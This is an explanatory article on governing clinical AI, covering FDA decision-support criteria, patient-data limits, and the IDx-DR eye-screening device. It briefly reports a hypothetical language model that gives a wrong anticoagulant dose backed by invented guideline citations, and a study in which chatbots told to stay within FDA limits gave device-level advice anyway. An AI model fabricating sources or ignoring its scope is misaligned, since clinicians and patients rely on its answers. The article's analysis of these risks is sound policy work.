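# Human authority and patient-data limits in clinical AI

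## How clinical AI reaches patients, and which rules apply

Clinical AI is machine-learning software that informs or makes decisions about patient care. Hospitals use it to read scans, estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, and draft medical notes. Doctors also ask it clinical questions. In a few places, it acts before any clinician has seen its output.

Most clinical AI is subject to both medical device law, which covers whether the software is safe and accurate enough for its purpose, and privacy law, which covers the patient records it runs on and learns from. Much of the argument about governing clinical AI concerns whether a clinician keeps the final say, when a developer may train a model on patient records, and whether the people who check a model can get the records they need.

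### The main kinds of clinical AI

Image readers take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the eye and return findings. The tool in LungIMPACT, a large trial in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), is typical. It produces a second copy of every chest X-ray with the suspicious region marked and the findings labelled, and it flags abnormal cases for urgent reading (*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*).

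A risk score is a probability that a model calculates from the test results, vital signs and history in a patient's record, such as the probability that a patient on a ward will deteriorate or will return after discharge. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The survey also counts non-clinical tools for billing and scheduling, but the most common use was predicting how inpatients' conditions would progress.

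Chatbots for clinicians have spread much faster. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers medical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The study covered 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent 270 million queries. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where a chatbot is most useful but a wrong answer is probably hardest to spot.

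Note-writing tools listen to a consultation and draft the entry for the record, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Good figures on their use are scarce. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had some form of generative AI in the electronic record, but that figure also covers uses other than note-writing. These tools make no decisions about care, but a mistake in a note can mislead the next person who reads it.

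Systems that act on their own are still uncommon. Oxipit's ChestLink writes reports on some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In the United States, an eye-screening device gives a diagnosis without a doctor, and Utah has a trial of AI prescription renewals.

### How much the clinician decides

A hospital can use the same X-ray reader in several ways, so the kind of software does not determine how much authority a person keeps. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for procedures. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI by the role its output has in care. A simpler four-step scale can be drawn from it.

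At the lowest step, the AI only provides information. For example, a ward nurse sees that a patient's risk score has jumped and decides what, if anything, to do. The AMA calls such software "assistive" if it only points to relevant data and "augmentative" if it derives a new measure, such as a score.

One step up, the AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and nothing happens until a clinician accepts it. This step includes models that suggest treatments, which about 45% of hospitals with predictive AI used in 2024, according to Chang and colleagues. The AMA calls this step "autonomous, Level I" because the software reaches its conclusion unaided. The label can be confusing, because what matters for the patient is whether the output takes effect before a clinician approves it. "Autonomous system" is a useful name only when it does. Software that informs or recommends is decision support,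 because the clinician still makes the decision.

Other clinical AI acts unless someone stops it. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes one such system, introduced at a polyclinic in Singapore in January 2025. The AI sorts each chest X-ray as normal or abnormal, which sets its default route. Abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist for a report the same day. For normal ones, the clinic doctor may look at the image and act straight away, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. The doctor can override either route. The AI controls only an X-ray's place in the queue, but its sorting takes effect without anyone's approval.

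At the top of the scale, the AI acts and people check a sample of its work afterwards. The AMA's Level III comes close. The software starts an action by itself, the action continues until a doctor intervenes, and doctors review performance, typically over many cases. ChestLink is an example of software that acts by itself. According to Oxipit, it reports alone only when it is highly certain that an X-ray shows nothing abnormal, and it sends the rest to a radiologist. This leaves it a small share of the work. In a Danish test reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologists judged 429 X-rays normal, and the software identified 120 of them with high confidence. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the exams. Once such a system runs without supervision, a radiologist can catch a wrong report only after it has gone out.

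Human oversight means a person's ability and duty to understand, check, override or stop an AI system. Clinicians who formally have this power may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Who answers for what

The maker designs the model, tests it and submits it to a device regulator, which decides whether the product may go on sale for its stated purpose. That regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies do most of the assessing. The FDA does not review some decision support software, because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the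 agency interprets that exclusion.

FDA clearance does not show that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

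Much of the work therefore falls to the hospital, which chooses the product, tests it on its own patients, trains staff and monitors performance after launch. In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first professional guidance on these tasks for imaging, whose subjects include acceptance testing, monitoring and privacy compliance, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% did it for all or most of their models. Another 18% of respondents, usually the people who knew most about their hospital's health IT, did not know whether the hospital did any. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, which may indicate thorough scrutiny or a lack of clear responsibility. The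 July 2026 research review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concluded that direct evidence on live monitoring is still limited.

Half of the hospitals with predictive AI had built at least some of it themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports his argument and three experts' support for it.

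The clinician is responsible for the individual patient's care, and therefore for the decision to follow or reject the software's suggestions. The extent of that responsibility is disputed. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported in October that US provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the agency received hundreds of comments on generative AI devices, including those from the provider groups.

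Privacy regulators enforce the rules on who may use patient data and for what, and are not mainly concerned with how well the AI reads X-rays. They include the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the data protection authorities of EU countries.

### One chest X-ray, three uses of data

Suppose a family doctor sends a patient with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. The hospital can run a model on the image, use the image to check the model, or supply the image for training.

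Running the model is the simplest of these, and its purpose is this patient's care. The software takes the X-ray and returns a marked copy and a priority, and the result goes into the patient's record. Image-reading software usually contains a locked model, whose parameters do not change until the maker releases a new version, so the model does not learn from the X-ray.

Evaluators check a model by comparing its output with the truth, or the nearest thing available. They usually report sensitivity, the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which the output played no part in care, of a commercial model on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS sites. Sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97% and specificity was 35%, so the model missed 3 of every 100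 abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged 65 of every 100 normal ones. Software with these results is reasonably good at identifying which X-rays can wait, but poor at identifying which are urgent.

The nearest thing to the truth is often the radiologist's report, and it is not always near enough. In LungIMPACT, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays. The AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of them. Experts reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and found nothing to act on in 21,511. The researchers also followed the patients, and 558 turned out to have lung cancer:

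| Reading of the chest X-ray | Patients later diagnosed with lung cancer |
|---|---|
| AI and radiologist both abnormal | 450 |
| AI abnormal, radiologist normal | 53 |
| AI normal, radiologist abnormal | 22 |
| AI and radiologist both normal | 33 |

A check that only compared the AI with the report would have counted the 33 patients in the bottom row as successes. The trial was designed to test whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue leads to earlier diagnosis, which the AI's accuracy figures could not show. Moving them up cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the follow-up showed that patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way, and their cancer diagnoses came no sooner.

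Clinical AI needs checking after launch because its accuracy can fall when a hospital replaces its scanners or its patient population changes, a problem known as drift. One way to watch for drift is to pool results from many sites. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a US registry that does this, comparing AI results with radiologists' reports. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital must send technical data about the image, the AI's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the report. The date of the study is the only identifying health information required. This limits the private information hospitals share, but the registry judges the AI against the radiologist's report, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed would count as agreement.

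In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used past X-rays at two NHS trusts to simulate live monitoring of two commercial AI products. Software processed the images at each hospital, and only aggregate figures left the site. The software looked for unusual images and for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report a given finding, after allowing for age and sex. It also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's output. These checks don't need a confirmed diagnosis. They can show that something has changed, but a person must then find out whether the AI has become worse.

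Training is a third use of the same X-ray. A developer pairs the image with a label, such as the eventual diagnosis, adds it to many thousands of others and adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels. Doing this with new data after the first release is called retraining. It improves the developer's product but does not directly benefit the patient with the cough. In practice, training is hard to separate from checking, because the cases that experts re-read after a disagreement are the ones a developer would most like to train on. The ACR keeps the two separate by contract and design. Commercial language models extract the findings from its reports, but the companies behind those models do not get the text.

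### The records that a check needs

Secondary use is any use of health data for something other than the care of the patient it came from. Training an AI system is plainly secondary use, but checking how well one works is harder to classify. A hospital's audit of its own AI X-ray reader is close to ordinary care, while use of the same records by a national registry or the manufacturer is further from it.

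The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK has kept in adapted form, limits such uses through two principles in particular. Data minimisation allows an organisation to collect and use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation forbids it to use data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible. In the US, HIPAA sets separate rules for health data held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes how a large UK teaching hospital applies the GDPR principles when it tests AI. A script strips identifiers from the images on the hospital's own server, and only trained and approved researchers can extract the images.

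Removing identifying details from a patient's record limits what anyone can learn from it later. De-identified data are records without names and other direct identifiers. Whether they still count as personal data depends on the law and on the risk that someone could re-identify the patient. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of the name, and someone keeps the key separately. With the key, the hospital can add a cancer diagnosis to an X-ray six months later. Data are anonymous when nobody could reasonably trace them to a person. Anonymous data protect privacy best but are the least useful for checking whether the AI was right, because nobody can add the later diagnosis.

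Checking a clinical AI model requires records of what it did and what happened to patients afterwards, but privacy rules limit how much of that anyone may keep, for how long and who may see it. Retention limits that don't come from privacy law can also prevent checks. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the data from the second hospital trust after that period had passed, so they could report on image quality and AI outputs for the first trust only. Patient outcomes can take much longer than 30 days to emerge. In LungIMPACT, patients whose X-rays both the AI and the radiologist had read as normal waited a median of 177 days for their cancer diagnosis.

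## The US test for software that leaves the decision to a clinician

In the United States, a clinician's authority over a decision helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that supports it. Decision-support software can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if it explains its recommendations well enough for a clinician to check them. The maker can then sell it without FDA review. Evans and Ossorio (2018) point out in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* that such software also falls outside the agency's usual system for reporting harm.

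Evans and Ossorio, two law professors, trace the rule to 2013, when the FDA and regulators abroad defined stand-alone software that counts as a medical device. Software companies feared broad regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law. Congress responded with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016 and excluded five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA had already chosen not to regulate several of them, such as programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The status of decision-support software was less settled, and Congress excluded only some of it.

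### The four criteria

Decision support is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of the Act's criteria:

1. Inputs: the software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
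3. Recommendations: it supports or advises a health care professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Independent review: it lets the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The criteria on inputs and information classify software by the data it uses. In its current guidance, the FDA treats a radiologist's written report as medical information and the scan as an image. A single blood glucose result is information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software is also a device if it uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally don't count as a pattern.

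The recommendations criterion covers only software for professionals, so a program that advises patients directly is a device. The FDA also requires the software to recommend rather than direct, so a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not.

Independent review matters most for the clinician's authority because it gives the clinician the means to disagree with the software. The FDA recommends that the maker explain what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The maker should also describe how developers built and tested the algorithm and what data they used. The software should point out gaps in the patient's record, such as a missing test result. These recommendations aren't binding, and a maker may find another way to make review possible.

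Small differences in what software discloses can determine whether it counts as a device. Two programs in the FDA's examples rank approved drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer program is exempt because it identifies the full study reports and shows the doctor which studies best match the patient, while the depression program is a device because it does neither. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because doctors cannot see which parts of the record it used, whether the developers kept training and test cases separate, or which variables drove the result.

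### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. It issued a looser version on 6 January 2026, then reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The agency did not ask for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

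| Issue | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the recommendations criterion, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | No general statement; the FDA gives examples of scores it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the criteria on recommendations and independent review | Fails independent review; many examples still cite both criteria |
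| Automation bias | A reason to reject single answers and urgent uses | A concern under independent review, especially for urgent uses |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user |

The FDA still reads the Act as classifying software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but it has announced enforcement discretion, which means it does not enforce the device requirements for that software. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, describes such software as potentially exempt, which goes further than the guidance. The distinction matters because, as Gonzalez and Newberger observe, the FDA could withdraw its discretion without any change in the law. The law firm Covington notes that the agency has not explained how to judge whether only one option is "clinically appropriate".

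The change on risk scores may affect more products. The FDA will now leave alone software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will still regulate such software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance does not specify how far in the future the predicted event must be for software to avoid review. The FDA's other examples clarify this only a little. It accepts a score for the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but not one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements.

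The FDA changed its reasoning about urgent decisions more than its policy on them. It now relies mainly on the independent review criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. According to Covington, the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

In 2022 the FDA argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list. It has dropped that argument without offering evidence against it, but still warns that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley criticises the agency for citing only a 2004 aeronautics paper on automation bias. Researchers have since tested the bias directly in doctors, but the FDA cites none of those trials.

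Makers can also disclose less about how an algorithm works. The FDA now warns against information overload and wants the most useful details first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this, because the 2022 requirements seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. The FDA still recommends describing the training data and validation studies, so doctors should be able to find out whether developers tested the software on patients like theirs, but they may learn less about how it reaches its answers.

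### One antibiotic program in three versions

Suppose a company sells a program that suggests antibiotics for hospital patients with an infection. It takes symptoms, allergies, earlier prescriptions and laboratory test results from the patient's record. The test results count as medical information because the laboratory has already produced them. The program gives the doctor, who has all afternoon to choose, a list of several suitable drugs with the guideline passage that supports each one. It also warns that a kidney test is missing.

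This version probably meets all four criteria. If the program named only one drug, it would have been a device under the 2022 guidance. The FDA now would not enforce device requirements for it, provided that no other drug was clinically appropriate. The FDA gives a similar example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

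The company then markets the program to emergency departments to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tell staff which drug to start immediately. The data and the model are the same, but the program is now a device, because the exemption depends on the clinician's judgement and the clinician may have no time to exercise it. The FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of regulated software.

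In the last version, the program also analyzes a chest scan for pneumonia before it suggests a drug. It fails the inputs criterion, so it isn't exempt even if it explains its suggestion well and the doctor has time to review it. It could become exempt again if a radiologist read the scan and the program used only the written report. The clinician's final say is necessary for the exemption but not sufficient, and the FDA will still regulate image-reading software even if a radiologist checks every result.

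### Whether a doctor can review a language model's answer

A doctor can easily review a program that looks up a guideline and quotes it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, is harder to review because it generates text from patterns learned in training. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Xu, 2026) argues that such models fail the independent review criterion for several reasons. The model's internal calculations don't form a chain of reasoning that a doctor can inspect, and an explanation it writes afterwards is just more output. Its citations may be invented, or may be real but fail to support the claim. It also tends to give one confident answer, which hides its uncertainty.

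Xu illustrates the danger with an invented case. An 82-year-old patient weighing 58 kg needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice daily if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model reads the record correctly but recommends 5 mg, citing guideline text that does not exist. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

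A stated rationale is not enough here, because it is false. But the case also weakens the claim that a doctor cannot review a language model's answer. Although the doctor could not inspect the model's calculations, they could have caught the mistake by comparing three numbers with the prescribing information.

Whether a language model can meet the criterion therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical evidence for a recommendation, a model can do so by linking its claims to sources that the doctor has time to open. If it means the process that produced the answer, probably no large language model can. The FDA's examples mostly fit the first reading, since they emphasise guidelines and study reports. The mammogram example is closer to the second, because the doctor also needs to know which variables influenced the result. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), by the law firm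 McDermott Will & Schulte, advises makers of language-model products to consider whether clinicians can get access to the training data. A maker that builds on another company's model may not have that information itself.

Evans and Ossorio described this difficulty years before medical chatbots became common. They imagined a model that predicts longer survival for cancer patients with green cars than for those with red ones. Its predictions might be accurate, but a doctor could not judge the reason for them. They suggested that the FDA could limit the number of variables in an acceptable explanation, or require makers to show the output to a panel of doctors and ask whether it made sense. The FDA has only noted that some developers may need to test usability. Its 2026 guidance mentions AI only in passing and, according to Covington, does not settle how the criteria apply to chatbots for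 clinicians.

The legal test may also be easier to pass than its wording suggests, because it concerns what the maker intends. According to Evans and Ossorio, a maker's own statements usually establish its intent, even if it knows that doctors use the product differently. The FDA could reject a maker's claim by showing that the software is too opaque for any doctor to review, but it would need a standard for judging opacity. Once the product is on sale, a doctor may legally rely on it alone, but is generally liable if a patient is then injured.

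Chatbots are also hard to confine to their intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's criteria. Both readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a doctor can still move from a question about a guideline to one about an emergency in the same conversation. Many US clinicians already use chatbots such as OpenEvidence, while MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

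### The dispute over the looser rule

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in January 2026, said the new guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Makers of exempt software avoid the cost and delay of FDA review, and hospitals can get it sooner. The change also removes an incentive for makers to add worse treatments to a correct answer just to avoid regulation. Covington explains that the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate.

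Supporters also point out that the Act itself mentions neither urgency nor single answers. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) argued that the FDA's reading was narrower than Congress intended. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar objection in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The FDA had apparently relied heavily on the Act's use of the plural "recommendations", which is weak support for a ban on single answers. The objection is weaker on urgency, because the Act refers to independent review, and a doctor with no time to read an explanation cannot independently review it.

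Strict rules can also keep better software from patients. Evans and Ossorio warned that simple programs based on existing guidelines would reach the market quickly, while models that learn from patients' outcomes would face long delays. The guidelines may rest on poor evidence, and a doctor who overrides a well-tested model may be making a mistake.

The main argument against the looser rule is that doctors may follow software that nobody outside the company has checked. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that makers have not properly validated. A doctor can judge whether a recommendation makes sense for one patient, but this is a poor substitute for validation because discovering that a score is unreliable for a particular group takes data on many patients.

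NarxCare, a proprietary program that produces opioid risk scores, has not gone through premarket review, according to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*. The paper cites growing reports that patients, particularly in marginalised communities, have been refused pain treatment because of their scores. Doctors may be unable to review the basis of a score, which would be grounds for treating the program as a device. But NarxCare was in use while the 2022 guidance still classed risk scores for specific conditions as device outputs, and that stricter wording did not bring it under review. Returning to that wording might not help unless the FDA also enforced it.

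The FDA reopened some of these questions in August 2026 with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the agency is considering two scales of risk. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving non-directive information to acting with full autonomy. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The scales would allow finer distinctions than a single line between exempt and regulated software, but they would apply only to software that is already a device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales and wants software outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside it.

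Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI tools are devices. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

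## An eye-screening device that diagnoses without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker, IDx, now trades as Digital Diagnostics and sells the device as LumineticsCore.

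The device checks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 Americans lose their vision to the disease each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx designed its device for family doctors' clinics, which many of these patients already visit.

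### From photograph to referral

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the centre of sharp vision. The clinic's computer sends them to the company's server, where an algorithm checks their quality within seconds and flags any that the operator needs to retake. In the trial that led to authorisation, operators who failed three times gave the patient pupil-widening drops and then tried up to three more times.

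A second algorithm then looks for disease. Separate detectors search for signs such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and another model combines their outputs into one result for the patient. A positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. After a negative result, the patient should repeat the test in 12 months.

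Family doctors should still review the result and advise the patient about any referral, according to the FDA decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. They should also refer patients who get no result even after the drops, because a cataract or serious retinopathy may be the reason. But they do not have to interpret the photographs, which many would not feel able to do.

### The 2018 trial

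Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Partway through, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before operated the device after four hours of training.

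IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. To protect the results, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to it until the data were final.

The reference standard was much more thorough than the test. Certified photographers widened every patient's pupils and took three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the test's images. They also scanned the macula for swelling, known as macular oedema. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the AI's output. Patients counted as having the disease if either eye had macular oedema or more than mild retinopathy.

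The main analysis covered the 819 patients who had both a grade from the centre and a result from the device. The device detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it. After correcting for the extra high-risk patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Without the correction, specificity was 89.5%. The device produced a result for 96.1% of the patients whose photographs the centre could grade, although almost a quarter of patients needed eye drops.

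The targets were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The sensitivity estimate was just above its target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

The device did better on the most dangerous disease. It flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. It also flagged 16 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. The Wisconsin readers had identified the swelling from photographs in only six of them.

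Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading standard. The trial did not test any doctors, so it cannot show that the device is better than a doctor. Still, the device's sensitivity of 87% looks respectable beside those figures.

### Results for 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes take the test, and 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, the results would be:

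| | Referred | Told to rescreen in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 84 | 816 | 900 |
| Total | 171 | 829 | 1,000 |

The device finds 87 of the 100 people with the disease and wrongly refers 84 people who don't have it. About half of those it refers have the disease, compared with 73% in the trial, where the disease was more than twice as common. A negative result is correct about 98% of the time. The table assumes that everyone gets a result. If 4% did not, as in the trial, about 40 people would need to see a specialist because they had no result.

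The 84 people wrongly referred lose some time and may worry, but a specialist examines them before anyone treats them. The 13 people the device misses are at greater risk. The FDA accepted this risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test could catch it, and because patients should still see an eye specialist every year.

That second reason is weak, since the device is meant for people who often skip those visits. Repeat tests may also help less than the FDA suggests. In a separate study, 24 people went through the whole procedure 10 times, and 23 of them got the same result every time. A device this consistent will probably miss the same patient again unless the disease has got worse. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because the device found nearly all the sight-threatening cases.

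### Results outside the trial

Later studies mostly support the trial's accuracy figures for patients whose photographs are usable. Ab Manan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled 13 studies with 13,233 participants and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%. But the results depend heavily on what researchers count as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which sensitivity was 91% by one grading scale and 68% by another.

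Unusable photographs are a bigger problem in practice than they were in the trial. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the device on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63.4% got a result. The researchers gave no pupil-widening drops and did not retake photographs that the software rejected, so the test was harder than the US procedure. Patients with small pupils or cataracts were especially likely to get no result. When the device gave a result, it rated the disease more severe than an ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%.

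Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital over a longer period, again without drops. Of the 313 with more than mild retinopathy, the device flagged 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. Its sensitivity was 90.2% among patients with a result but 52.7% among all patients. The lower figure counts the 130 without a result as missed, which is too harsh if the clinic refers them as the FDA's instructions require. But then 900 of the 1,716 patients would have needed to see an ophthalmologist, so the device would have avoided far fewer visits than the trial would suggest.

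In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, the device gave 795 patients a negative result, and two retina specialists agreed with every one. But the specialists looked at the same photographs as the device, so they could not have spotted disease outside the area photographed.

Even a correct result doesn't help a patient who never sees a specialist. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* found that 29.8% of patients who screened positive at a New Orleans hospital missed their eye appointment. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a randomised trial of young people with diabetes in which everyone offered an AI test completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way. But the trial's own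 report, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, found that only 16 of the 25 who tested positive saw a specialist within six months.

Some evidence suggests that the device helps people who get too little eye care. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins Medicine and linked AI screening to more visits to eye specialists by African-American patients. The analysis was exploratory and not randomised, so the link may have another cause.

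### What made autonomy acceptable

IDx-DR gives a yes-or-no result for one disease, diabetic retinopathy, in adults diagnosed with diabetes but not retinopathy. This narrow scope made it possible to test the device against a clear standard with 900 people. It also means that a negative result does not rule out other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device did not flag six of them. The FDA therefore requires a warning against using it to screen for other diseases.

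The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this type of device lists one report of harm, from 2025, involving glaucoma and raised pressure in the eye. The lack of other reports is weak evidence of safety, because a patient whose disease the device missed may not find out for years and may never connect the disease to the earlier screening.

The FDA also knew which model it was authorising. The version in the trial was locked, and IDx gave the agency a protocol that defined how large a change would require a new application. The company later filed such an application, which the FDA cleared in June 2022 after 269 days, according to 510k Database, a site that tracks FDA clearances. The delay is a drawback of keeping a model fixed, and the FDA has since created a quicker route for planned changes.

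Another condition was that a positive result leads to an examination rather than directly to treatment, so a specialist can correct a false alarm before it does much harm. An autonomous system that started laser treatment or prescribed a drug would need to be far more accurate, because nobody could correct its errors first.

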